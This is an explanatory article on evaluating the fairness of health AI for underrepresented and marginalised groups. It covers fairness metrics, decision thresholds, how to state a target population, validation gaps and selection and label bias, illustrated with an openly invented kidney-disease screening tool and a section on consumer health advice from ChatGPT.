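# Measuring fairness in health AI for underrepresented and marginalised groups: defining the target population, the subgroups and the metrics

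## What a fairness metric compares, and for whom

In medicine, a fairness metric is a number that compares how well an AI system works for different groups of patients. It might compare how often the system misses a disease in women and in men, or how far off its risk estimates are for two ethnic groups. Most of these systems are clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has a condition now or will have some outcome later. PREDICT, for example, estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will survive five years. The models range from short regression equations to deep neural networks. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there are more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease alone, and that very few models of any kind reach routine practice.

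Fairness checks are rarer still. *What is Fair?* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review in which only 5% of studies using machine learning to identify patients' conditions from electronic health records assessed fairness. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide beforehand whom the system is for, whose data can stand in for them, and which groups to compare.

### From a probability to a decision

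Suppose a health service wants to find adults who have chronic kidney disease (a lasting loss of kidney function, or damage to the kidneys) and do not know it. It installs a tool in its general practices. The tool reads the health record of every registered adult without a diagnosis of kidney disease and estimates the probability that they have the disease now. If the estimate is 10% or more, the tool flags the record and the practice invites the person for blood and urine tests.

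This tool and all its numbers below are invented, but the problem is real. Yoo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MERWACS*, note that the disease often progresses silently until a late stage, that newer drugs can slow it, and that laboratory testing for everybody would be costly. Their own machine learning tool uses 12 items, such as age, body measurements and medical history, to select which people aged 50 and over to test.

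The 10% is the decision threshold, the level of risk at which someone acts. Choosing it requires a judgement about harms and benefits. If ten people each have a risk of exactly 10%, testing them all will, on average, find one case and give nine people a needless test. A health service that sets its threshold at 10% therefore judges that the benefit of finding one case equals the harm of nine needless tests. In general, a threshold t implies that the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a case found equals t/(1 − t), which is 1/9 here.

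Reasonable people set this ratio differently. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps clinicians decide between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and at 40%, up to three unnecessary operations for every two necessary ones.

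Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should come from medical reasoning of this kind. They object to the common shortcut of picking the threshold with the largest sum of sensitivity and specificity (both defined below), because it treats the two as equally important, which in medicine they almost never are. Yoo and colleagues used that shortcut to report the accuracy of their kidney tool, although they also examined its usefulness over a range of thresholds. The choice of threshold matters for fairness because any comparison of missed cases or false alarms between groups holds only at the threshold used.

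### The basic measures

Now suppose that researchers test the kidneys of 10,000 adults, flagged or not, so that they know the truth about each of them.

| | Has kidney disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 1,800 | 2,500 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 7,200 | 7,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, here 700 of 1,000, or 70%. The other 300 are missed cases. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 7,200 of 9,000, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 700 of 2,500, or 28%.

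Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, but a doctor and patient looking at a flag don't yet know whether the patient has the disease. Positive predictive value fits their situation better because it is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all people who have the disease. If only 5% of the 10,000 people had kidney disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the tool would flag 350 people with the disease and 1,900 without it, and the positive predictive value would drop from 28% to about 16%.

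Two further measures use the estimated probabilities directly, without a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) measures how well the model ranks people. The curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition has a higher estimated probability than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration measures how closely estimated risks match what happens. If a well-calibrated tool gives each of 100 people a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition.

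A model can rank patients well but estimate their risk badly. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, its AUROC was a high 0.91, but 434 women had malignant tumours, while the model's probabilities added up to only about 353. Van Calster and colleagues give a more extreme example in which every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking does, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be advised against advanced surgery. An evaluator who compares only AUROC between two groups could therefore find them equal even though the model badly underestimates risk in one.

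### Comparing groups

A fairness metric compares a quantity like these across groups, usually as a difference or a ratio. The characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, ethnicity or disability, is the sensitive attribute, and the patients who share one value of it form a subgroup. Reporting performance separately for each subgroup is called disaggregated evaluation. The idea predates its use in AI. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) note in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be reported separately by race, gender and age.

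They argue for it with a numerical example. A test set has 100 people, 90 from group A and 10 from group B, and a system is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which sounds fine, but its accuracy for group B is zero.

A tool can perform worse for a large group as well as a small one. Suppose the 10,000 adults in the kidney example are half women and half men, and that 600 of the women and 400 of the men have the disease. The tool flags 390 of those women and 310 of those men. Sensitivity is then 65% for women and 77.5% for men, a gap of 12.5 percentage points that can't be seen in the overall figure of 70%. Specificity is 80% for both, so the tool also flags 880 healthy women and 920 healthy men.

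Other metrics give different results for the same 10,000 people. Positive predictive value is higher for women (31% against 25%) because the disease is more common among them. The tool flags almost the same share of each group, 25.4% of women and 24.6% of men. So even with every calculation correct, the tool can look worse for women, better for women or similar for both, depending on the metric.

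*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) identifies 63 distinct fairness metrics from a decade of literature, only 19 of them designed for health care. One compares subgroups on net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at the chosen threshold.

The effect of a performance gap on patients depends on the kind of error. Lower sensitivity means more missed cases and later treatment. Poor calibration can affect two groups in opposite ways. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk score for type 2 diabetes, the Framingham Offspring score, that tended to underestimate risk in Black people and overestimate it in White people. If a clinic offered prevention to everyone above a fixed score, some Black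 patients who needed it would go without. Even so, the presence or absence of a gap does not prove whether a model is fair. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that equal performance is an unreliable guide to fairness when the data reflect real-world disparities, even if they represent the population well.

### The people the system is for, and the people in the data

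Every figure so far describes the 10,000 adults who were tested, but the health service bought the tool for other people too. Epidemiologists distinguish three groups. The target population is everyone the system is meant for, in a stated setting and at a stated point in care. The source of the data is the pool from which a study draws its participants. The study sample is the people whose data the researchers use. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* gives the example of a study that aims to draw conclusions about all people in the EU, recruits from everyone living in Parma, and uses data from those who take part.

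For the kidney tool, the target population is all adults without a kidney disease diagnosis who are registered with the service's general practices. The source might be those whose practices agree to share records. The sample is the 10,000 people who came in for tests. Each step leaves some people out, and those left out are seldom a random selection.

UK Biobank, a much-used research cohort of about 500,000 people, shows how much a sample can differ from its source population. Its organisers invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived within 25 miles of an assessment centre, and 5.5% took part. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) found that participants were older than non-participants, more often female, and more likely to live in less deprived areas. Participants were also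 healthier. According to *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, 4.4% of them reported poor health, compared with 9.3% of the eligible population in the census. The cohort's large size does not correct these differences.

Researchers' own rules can narrow a sample just as sharply. Yoo and colleagues started from 135,311 participants in American health surveys and kept 13,619. They excluded people under 50, which fits the tool's purpose, but they also excluded anyone missing kidney measurements or any of 113 candidate items, which has nothing to do with whom the tool is for. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, the current reporting guideline for prediction models, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) ask researchers to describe the target population, the data sources and the eligibility criteria separately, so that readers can see where they differ.

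### Underrepresented is not the same as marginalised

An underrepresented group is one whose share of the study sample is smaller than its share of the target population, which anyone with the two percentages can check. A marginalised group is one that social conditions or institutions put at a disadvantage, whether or not it is well represented in any dataset. A group can be either one without being the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Quite often a group is both, as are residents of deprived areas in UK Biobank.

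A group can be underrepresented without being marginalised. Men make up 45.4% of UK Biobank participants but 49.2% of the eligible population, yet few people would call British men marginalised because of their sex. The kidney example could also include a few hundred wealthy adults who are registered with a general practice but see private doctors for nearly everything. Their practice records would contain little and few of them would appear in the sample, even though their care is excellent.

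Women with kidney disease are the opposite case. A Stockholm project followed more than 200,000 adults whose blood tests met the usual criterion for poor kidney filtration, 55% of them women. Doctors had tested both sexes' blood about equally often. Yet *Sex and gender differences in the management of chronic kidney disease* reports that 3.4% of the women had a kidney disease diagnosis in their records, compared with 6.9% of the men. Doctors were also less likely to refer the women to kidney specialists.

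It is less clear how large a disadvantage this is. *Gender disparities in Swedish specialized nephrology care* (Welander, Salzinger and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,478 patients with advanced disease who had reached a specialist. In this group the gap in diagnosis was smaller, with 92% of women and 93% of men diagnosed, though it persisted after adjustment for age, kidney function and other illnesses. Women were slightly less likely to receive several recommended drugs, but they were also less likely to start dialysis or receive a transplant, and less likely to die before doing so. The evidence supports the claim that Swedish women with kidney disease get fewer diagnoses and somewhat less of the recommended treatment, but not that they fare worse in the end.

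The same two studies show that representation depends on the dataset. Women were 55% of the Stockholm adults with poor kidney function but 37% of the patients in the specialist registry. Part of that difference is probably biological, since the registry covers later-stage disease and men's kidneys tend to fail faster. If a developer trained a general-practice tool on the registry, women would still be underrepresented in the training data, despite being the majority of the Stockholm adults with poor kidney function.

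The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Recruiting more people helps when a group is missing from the data (selection bias), but does little when the group is well represented and its records are wrong (label bias). If the kidney tool were trained on recorded diagnoses, thousands of women with undiagnosed disease would be labelled healthy, and adding more women would repeat the error. A group can also be represented in proportion to its size and still include too few people to analyse. A group that makes up 1% of both the target population and the 10,000 contributes 100 adults, of whom perhaps ten have the disease, far too few to estimate sensitivity precisely.

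### The order of the choices

Barocas and colleagues stress that the choices behind a disaggregated evaluation are not independent of one another. An evaluator who finds a group too small to measure may have to go back and look for other data. Still, each choice narrows the ones after it, and for the kidney tool a sensible order is this:

1. Population: which adults is the tool for, in which practices, and at what point in their care?
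2. Data: who in that population is missing from the records, and whose kidney disease do the records get wrong?
3. Groups: which attributes matter here, and where do the lines between groups fall?
4. Metric: which errors harm patients most, and which quantity captures them?
5. Sample size: how many people with and without the disease does each group need?
6. Combinations: what about older women of one ethnic group, whom separate results by age, sex and ethnicity can hide?
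7. Interpretation: does a gap come from the tool, from the data, or from real differences between the groups?
8. Decision: should the health service use the tool, change it, restrict it or drop it?

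## Stating the target population

An evaluator of the kidney tool needs a written statement of whom the tool is for before looking at any data. Until the target population is defined, nobody can work out whether a group is underrepresented. Clinicians ask for the same information. In the interviews reported in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, most participants wanted to compare their patient with the people whose data trained the model, to judge whether to rely on it.

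### Five questions

Guidance for developers mostly agrees on what to write down. *Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) starts with the target population, the outcome, the healthcare setting, the users and the decisions that the predictions will inform. The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), gives manufacturers a similar list in *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023). For a fairness evaluation, the list reduces to five questions. The decision is the easiest place to start because it determines much of the rest.

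1. Which decision will the prediction inform? For the kidney tool, practice staff decide whom to invite for tests.
2. At what moment will the tool make its prediction? The moment limits the information it can use. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, give the example of a model for use before surgery that predicts death within 28 days. It can't rely on anything that staff measure during the operation or afterwards.
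3. In what setting? General practices and hospital clinics see different patients, even when the diagnosis is the same. The setting also includes the country, the equipment and the training of whoever uses the tool.
4. Which people will be there at that moment? The answer gives age limits, the diagnoses people must have or must not have, and how they come to be there.
5. Which of those people should not receive a prediction, and why? A review of AI in women's reproductive health, *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, recommends excluding people whose data arise in a materially different way, or for whom the resulting action would differ. Pregnancy is one of its examples. A developer who leaves people out only because the dataset held too few of them should give that as the reason.

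The target population statement should be precise enough that two people using it independently would select the same patients from a list. The MHRA adds that a device's stated purpose is probably unsuitable if the manufacturer could not gather clinical evidence that the device performs well enough for that purpose.

### "Validated for", never just "validated"

Once evaluators have stated the target population, they can check whether any existing test of the model applies to it. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) defines its title term as estimating how well a model performs in its intended population and setting. The paper's example is T-MACS, which estimates the probability of a heart attack in patients who come to an emergency department with chest pain. Its developers built it with data from a hospital in Manchester and tested it in other Manchester hospitals.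 Those results are the targeted validation that a hospital in Greater Manchester needs if it wants to use T-MACS.

A hospital in London would learn much less from them and should run a new test on its own patients. To use T-MACS across the UK, researchers would have to test it in many hospitals and measure how much its performance varied. If it varied little, they could have some confidence in how it would perform in hospitals that were not tested. Researchers have also tested T-MACS in Australia and New Zealand. Sperrin and colleagues consider that study of little use for British hospitals but very valuable for anyone thinking of using the model in those two countries.

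Three things can make a model's performance change from place to place. Patients may differ in characteristics such as age and other illnesses. The condition may be more common in one place than another. The link between a predictor and the outcome may also differ, so that a symptom that strongly predicts a heart attack in one hospital predicts it less strongly in another. A model can therefore be validated only for particular populations and settings, and calling it "validated" without naming them is meaningless.

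The same applies to a fairness result. Suppose T-MACS missed equal shares of women's and men's heart attacks in Manchester. The shares could still differ in London, where the women who come in with chest pain might be older or wait longer before coming.

An external test, meaning one on data not used in development, isn't always necessary. If a hospital develops a model for its own patients, using a large sample of them, a careful internal validation can be enough, and results from other hospitals would add little. The validation has to correct for models' tendency to perform best on the data used to develop them, and Sperrin and colleagues say it should also include demographic subgroups.

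Suitable data from the target population often don't exist. Hospital B, for example, may have to rely on a test done in Hospital C. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the two a validation gap, and recommend describing it by comparing the settings, patients and eligibility rules. With enough data, researchers can also fit a membership model, which predicts from a patient's characteristics which population the patient comes from. The more accurate its predictions, the more the populations differ. Researchers can then state the assumptions needed for the results to apply to Hospital B, and correct for some differences by reweighting, which the next section covers.

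Running a full new test in every hospital would be expensive, and Sperrin and colleagues don't require one if earlier tests used sufficiently similar populations and the model has been shown to generalise. They set no cut-off for "sufficiently similar", so that is a matter of judgement.

### Putting the gap on paper

*An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* (Alpers and Westphal, 2026) offers a more formal way to describe the gap. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the population to which it refers. The framework defines it by six attributes. The prediction task, the model or algorithm, and the performance criteria are static, meaning they stay the same wherever the model is used. The clinical context, the patient population and the technical requirements, such as how complete a record has to be, are mutable,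 meaning they may differ between the development data and the place of use.

The researcher fills in the six attributes twice. The first version, the theoretical estimand, describes the planned use. The second, the empirical estimand, describes what the available data can test. All the differences between them, taken together, are the validation gap. For the kidney tool, the two versions might look like this:

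| Attribute | Planned use | Test on 10,000 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction task (static) | Kidney disease present now, estimated from the health record | Same |
| Model (static) | Version 1, flagging at 10% | Same |
| Performance criteria (static) | Sensitivity, specificity and calibration in each subgroup | Same |
| Clinical context (mutable) | Every practice in the service, from next year | Practices that agreed to share records, last year |
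| Patient population (mutable) | All registered adults without a diagnosis | Those who came in for tests |
| Technical requirements (mutable) | Any record, however short | At least 12 months of records |

The gap is in the last three rows, and each of them could affect some groups more than others.

To see how much the choice of estimand matters, Alpers and Westphal used data from a 1990s stroke trial to predict death within 14 days. Using the five countries with the most patients, they compared how well models ranked new patients by risk in the countries that supplied the training data and in a country left out. The AUROC was on average only 0.012 lower in the new country (95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.051 to a gain of 0.028), but the difference varied a good deal between countries. With 5,000 training patients, their statistical model gave an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.83 for patients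 from the same countries, and between 0.67 and 0.88 for patients from a new one. The experiment shows that a developer can be much less sure how well a model will work in a new country, although it doesn't show that models usually perform much worse there.

Few researchers describe their target this carefully. Alpers and Westphal searched for papers on clinical prediction models and found that 13.9% of the abstracts from 2025 described an external validation. They then read 90 publications from 2021 that their search had flagged as containing one. In 55.6%, the authors specified what the validation tested, such as performance at another clinic or in a later period. Another 25.6% were vague, and 18.9% discussed external validation only as future work.

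Even the 55.6% is probably generous. When the two reviewers disagreed about a paper, they recorded the more specific category. A paper could also count as specific because its test data came from a different clinic, even if it never explained whom the model was for.

### How statements go wrong

Many researchers take their target population from a dataset instead of choosing one. Riley and colleagues observe that most external validation studies use data that were convenient or easy to collect locally. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, so a model tested only on its data is untested for anyone younger or older, whatever population its developers intended it for. Clinical trial data can cover an even narrower population. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a study in which only about 20% of people with schizophrenia and related disorders would have qualified for a typical trial. Those who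 would not have qualified had a higher risk of being hospitalised with psychosis, so a model built on trial data might underestimate the risk for most patients.

Even a clearly stated target population can differ from the patients in the test data. *A framework for validating AI in precision medicine* (Tsopra, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) describes a planned competition between AI systems that predict how patients with triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive form of the disease, respond to treatment. The target population is women with that diagnosis, but the test data come from women with at least three years of follow-up, high-quality records and a signed consent form.

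Each condition has a good reason, since nobody can check a prediction without knowing how the treatment went. But a doctor who uses the system on the day of diagnosis can't know who will still be in follow-up three years later. If the rule removed women who died or moved away before then, the test would leave out some of the patients for whom a correct prediction mattered most. Alpers and Westphal argue more generally that a rule about who receives a prediction cannot depend on the outcome, because the outcome is unknown when the prediction is made.

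A population can also be too broad to test. When a manufacturer doesn't fully define the population, MHRA assumes the largest one possible and expects evidence that the product is safe and effective across all of it. Its guidance gives the example of an invented product that monitors eye damage in "patients with diabetes", although the training data came only from people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes. In the rewritten statement, trained optometrists use the software to help identify the first stage of the eye disease in adults aged 40 to 70 with confirmed type 2 diabetes, on named scanners. This population is much smaller, but a study could test the product in it. For the kidney tool, "adults" would be just as hard to test, since it includes 20-year-old students, people on dialysis and 95-year-olds in nursing homes.

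Some exclusions look like technical details. *SMART* (Lohachab, Jung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for model cards, which are structured descriptions of what a model is for and how well it works. Its example card describes a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) over the next 12 months. The model is for hospital outpatients aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis and at least 12 months of recorded history, and the card excludes patients with "insufficient EHR history" (too short an electronic health record). Stating this rule on the card is good practice, because in many studies it appears only in the code that removes people before the analysis begins.

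A rule like this can remove a much larger share of one group than of another, even though it doesn't mention any group. Suppose a kidney tool with a 12-month rule serves 100,000 registered adults, of whom 10,000 moved to the country in the past five years. The rule removes 3,000 (30%) of these recent migrants and 4,500 (5%) of the other 90,000 adults. Overall it removes only 7.5% of people, which few readers would question. But any comparison of sensitivity between recent migrants and others will leave out the 3,000, because the tool never gives them an estimate.

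Requiring complete data, as Yoo and colleagues did for their kidney tool, has a similar effect, and a real screening programme could hardly insist on it. Developers can also cause the problem by choosing predictors that ordinary clinics don't measure, so that only well-equipped clinics can use a model intended for everyone with the disease. Efthimiou and colleagues cite a review of 75 prognostic models for multiple sclerosis in which 44 needed at least one item that primary care or a standard hospital was unlikely to have. They also mention an HIV model that requires a liver fibrosis score, which isn't routinely available in many places where HIV is common.

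Narrowing the stated target population after seeing the results is harder to judge. In the kidney example, the tool flagged 700 of the 1,000 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 70%. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 were under 40 and the tool flagged only ten of them. If the developer restricts the tool to people aged 40 and over, sensitivity rises to 690 of 900, or about 77%, although the tool hasn't changed. The gap between younger and older adults also disappears from the report. The restriction may still be right, and the section on reporting covers when to withhold a tool from a group. But the developer should publish the original statement and the result for under-40s next to the new statement.

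MHRA describes a more defensible case, also hypothetical, in which a manufacturer narrows the statement because evidence is missing. The software helps general practitioners detect gall bladder cancer on ultrasound, and the first statement covers adults aged 18 to 70. A review then finds that the data came from patients aged 43 to 79, more than 80% of them female, whom specialists had scanned at a single centre of excellence. The manufacturer limits the statement to ages 45 to 75, tests the software with general practitioners, and plans a further study of younger adults. These steps address the age range and the difference between specialists and general practitioners, but the example includes no remedy for the shortage of men, who remain in the stated population although they make up less than a fifth of the patients in the data.

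A statement of the target population can become inaccurate after it is written, for example when the tool is adopted in a new setting. Lohachab and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Its developer reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but an independent validation found 0.63. A difference in patients may explain the drop, but the two evaluations may also have differed in method.

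The other cause is time, since every tool goes into use after its test. Sperrin and colleagues point out that some gap in time is therefore always present, and they mention surgery and infectious disease as areas where predicted risks are especially prone to drift from real ones. Alpers and Westphal add that the gap keeps growing if the model stays fixed. If the developer instead retrains it every year on the latest ten years of data, the gap stays about the same length, but the evaluation then applies to a procedure for producing models rather than to one particular model.

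### When nobody has stated a population

General-purpose language models pose a more basic problem, because the companies behind them rarely name a patient population. ChatGPT answers health questions from anyone, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people ask it about health or wellness each week. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* (Chua, McMahon and Kos, 2026) compared the terms of service of five providers. All five warn users that the output may be wrong or that they shouldn't rely on it alone, and four also say that it is no substitute for professional advice.

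Device regulators act on the use a company intends, so a company that disclaims medical advice can stay outside the rules even while people use its product to decide on treatment. Chua and colleagues call this an intended use dilemma. At an MHRA workshop on language models in February 2026, participants from industry, medicine and regulation felt that a disclaimer was not enough, and that what a product does and the risks it poses should determine whether it counts as a medical device. The workshop report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, is not MHRA policy.

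ChatGPT Health, a version that can draw on a user's medical records, comes closer to having a stated population. OpenAI describes it as supporting medical care and not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Since July 2026, it has been available to US users aged 18 and over on the web and iOS. These conditions determine who can use it, but an evaluator can't tell from them which health problems the users have or what they are trying to decide.

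When the target population isn't stated, researchers who test these models have to assume one, often without noticing. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) criticises existing health benchmarks for often assuming a structured, professional context, whereas ordinary people ask open-ended and ambiguous questions over several messages. To see what people ask in practice, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers from Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan for *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*. They found 15,555 conversations about health and used another language model, Gemini, to score the safety of the answers. Gemini rated 20.6% to 26.3% of the conversations as high-risk, depending on the country.

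The user is often not the patient. Between 46% and 64% of the conversations were about the user's own health. In Nigeria, 11% of women's health conversations were about a dependant, compared with 1% of men's, and Brazil and Pakistan had smaller gaps in the same direction. An evaluator who recorded only the user's age and sex would therefore assign some questions about a sick child to the mother's age and sex group.

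Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also had Gemini rescore 5,657 of the conversations, adding a summary of what the user had revealed about their health in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations first scored as low-risk were rescored as high-risk. Fitness advice went from one of the safest-looking topics to one of the riskiest, because a workout that suits a healthy adult can harm someone recovering from surgery. Age had made little difference to the first scores, but with the added context, conversations from users aged 36 and over were 1.46 times as likely to move into the high-risk band as those from users aged 18 to 25.

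The paper concludes that a fixed scoring rubric assumes an "implicit average user". That seems right, although the size of the effect is uncertain. A language model scoring the advice may become more cautious after reading a list of someone's illnesses, whether or not the advice is unsafe, and no clinician checked the second set of scores. The participants were paid volunteers from a crowdwork platform, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young and male, so the rates don't describe those countries as a whole.

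The model also changes quickly. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) announced the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health in February. In that test, according to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergency cases. By June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. The 52% figure therefore applies to the version the researchers tested.

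An evaluator can still choose one use and write the missing target population statement for it. For example, the target population could be adults in Nigeria who ask a named version of ChatGPT about new symptoms, in themselves or a dependant, while deciding whether to see a doctor. That is narrow enough to test, and the evaluator can write more statements for other uses.

### The kidney tool's statement, rewritten

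A first draft for the kidney tool might be a single sentence:

> The tool identifies adults at risk of chronic kidney disease.

A stronger version answers all five questions:

> The tool is for people aged 18 or over who are registered with a general practice in this health service and have no diagnosis of chronic kidney disease in their records. It includes people with short or incomplete records, but excludes people who are pregnant, people receiving end-of-life care, and people whose kidney tests in the past 12 months were normal. On the first working day of each month, it estimates each eligible person's probability of having the disease now, using whatever their record contains that day. Practice staff offer blood and urine tests to everyone with an estimate of 10% or more. This statement applies to version 1 of the tool, and the service will review it every year.

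The revised statement replaces "at risk of" with "has the disease now", because "at risk of" could equally mean the risk of developing kidney disease over ten years, a different outcome that would need different data.

The target population is now registered adults with no diagnosis in their records, rather than simply "adults". This shows that the tool can't reach people without a general practice, such as some homeless people, so the service will have to find them in another way. The words "in their records" mean that the population includes people who have the disease but no recorded diagnosis. Many of them are women, since women with poor kidney function in the Stockholm study were about half as likely as men to have a recorded diagnosis.

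The tool makes its predictions at each monthly run. If it ran only during appointments, its population would include only people who see their doctor and would leave out anyone who finds it hard to get an appointment. Because the statement names the invitation and the 10% threshold, the evaluator knows that a missed case is a person with kidney disease who gets no invitation.

Because the service includes short and incomplete records, the developer has to build a tool that can produce an estimate from very little information, and the evaluator has to test it on people with such records. This is extra work, but if the tool does badly for these people, the evaluation will show it.

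Each exclusion has a medical reason. Pregnancy temporarily changes how the kidneys filter blood, and an early diagnosis would rarely help someone who is close to death. Among people tested recently, the statement excludes only those whose results were normal, because an abnormal result doesn't always lead to a diagnosis. The Stockholm women had abnormal results, and most still had no diagnosis. Excluding everyone tested in the past year would have removed many of the people the tool is meant to find.

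The last sentence limits the statement to one version of the tool and one health service. A neighbouring service that wants to use the tool will have to write its own statement and check whether the existing test fits.

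## Checking who is missing and whose outcomes are recorded wrongly

After writing down the target population, the evaluator can compare it with the people in the data. Some people may be missing, and others may have the wrong outcome recorded. Either problem can hide a gap between groups.

Suppose another health service installs the kidney tool in an area where 1,000 adults have kidney disease without knowing it. Of these, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B, an ethnic minority. The service has usable records for 855 of the people in group A, and the tool flags 684 of them. In group B it has usable records for 60 people, and the tool flags 48. Among people with usable records, sensitivity is 80% in both groups, so a standard fairness report would show no gap. But the tool has found 76% of all cases in group A and only 48% in group B.

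### Counting from need to measurement

The evaluator can count the people with kidney disease in each group at each of six steps to see where people drop out. The numbers, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Step | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Has kidney disease | 900 | 100 |
| Reaches care (has registered with a general practice) | 890 | 82 |
| Is recorded (the record has some medical content) | 880 | 74 |
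| Meets the criteria (no eligibility rule removes them) | 865 | 64 |
| Receives a score | 855 | 60 |
| Has a known outcome | 855 | 60 |

Group B loses 18 people at registration, and no change to the tool will include them. It loses another 14 because an eligibility rule excludes them or because the tool can't score a sparse record. The developer could include these 14 by changing the rule and the tool.

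The tool will miss anyone who never receives a score. It may well have flagged someone whose outcome is unknown, but that person can't be counted in the sensitivity figure. In this example the service tests everyone who has a score, so nobody drops out at the last step. In a real evaluation some people will decline the blood test, and the report should give the number who declined in each group.

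The share of all cases that the tool finds equals the share that receive a score, multiplied by the tool's sensitivity among those cases. For group B, that is 60% × 80% = 48%. Even a perfect tool would find only 60% of group B's cases, so improving the model would do less for this group than getting more of its members into the records.

The count starts with everyone in need, while the kidney tool's stated target population includes only registered adults. Among registered adults, the tool finds 77% of the cases in group A and 59% of those in group B. This gap is smaller but still large, and counting everyone in need shows how much the stated target population leaves out.

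The number of people who have the disease has to come from outside the records. An evaluator can estimate it by multiplying a group's size in the census by the prevalence found in a survey that tested a random sample of adults. If group B has 1,000 adults and the survey puts prevalence at 10%, about 100 have the disease. Surveys of small groups are imprecise, so the evaluator should repeat the calculation with lower and higher values. At a prevalence of 8% the tool would be finding 60% of group B's cases, and at 12% it would be finding 40%, both well below group A's 76%.

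### Who is absent from health data

Selection bias is distortion that arises when entry into the data depends on characteristics related to the result. A simple check is whether a group is underrepresented. Group B makes up 10% of the people with kidney disease but 6.6% of those in the data (60 of 915), about two-thirds of the share it should have.

The data can be flawed even when the shares are equal. If both groups had lost 40% of their cases, group B's share would still be 10%, but hundreds of people would be missing, so the evaluator needs the counts as well as the shares. The people who remain may also be unusual for their group, as UK Biobank's volunteers are unusually healthy.

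Recent evidence suggests that health data regularly leave out some kinds of people. The US Census Bureau and the University of North Carolina compared medical records with census data. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Research Finds Electronic Health Records Miss Key Parts* (2026) reports that the records miss people who did not seek care (more of them men than women), people who could not get it, such as the uninsured, and healthy people who did not need it. The University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society* points out that some patients who do reach care are unwilling to share their data because they don't trust those who would use it.

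Data from watches and phones have different gaps. In *Advancing health equity in proactive health management*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 108 studies of health monitoring and AI. They reported that younger, urban and better-off people are generally more likely to adopt these devices and keep using them, while older, rural and poorer people face persistent barriers. Adding wearable data to the kidney tool might therefore improve its average accuracy but worsen its coverage of group B.

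Runquist (2026) notes in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that US research on racial bias in health AI is most thorough on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. If nobody has reported problems with the data on another group, that may be because nobody has looked for them.

Comparing shares also requires knowing each person's group, which records often omit. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that many datasets record demographic details so poorly that nobody can assess who is represented. Data on underserved groups are more likely to be incomplete or wrong, and datasets can lump small groups into categories such as "other" or "mixed".

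Missing group labels can distort a fairness result even when the patients are in the data. Suppose 60 people in group B have the condition, but 10 of them have no ethnicity on record, and the tool flags only two of those 10. If it flags 46 of the other 50, the evaluator would report a sensitivity of 92% for group B, when the true figure is 48 out of 60, or 80%. The report should therefore have a separate row for people whose group is unknown.

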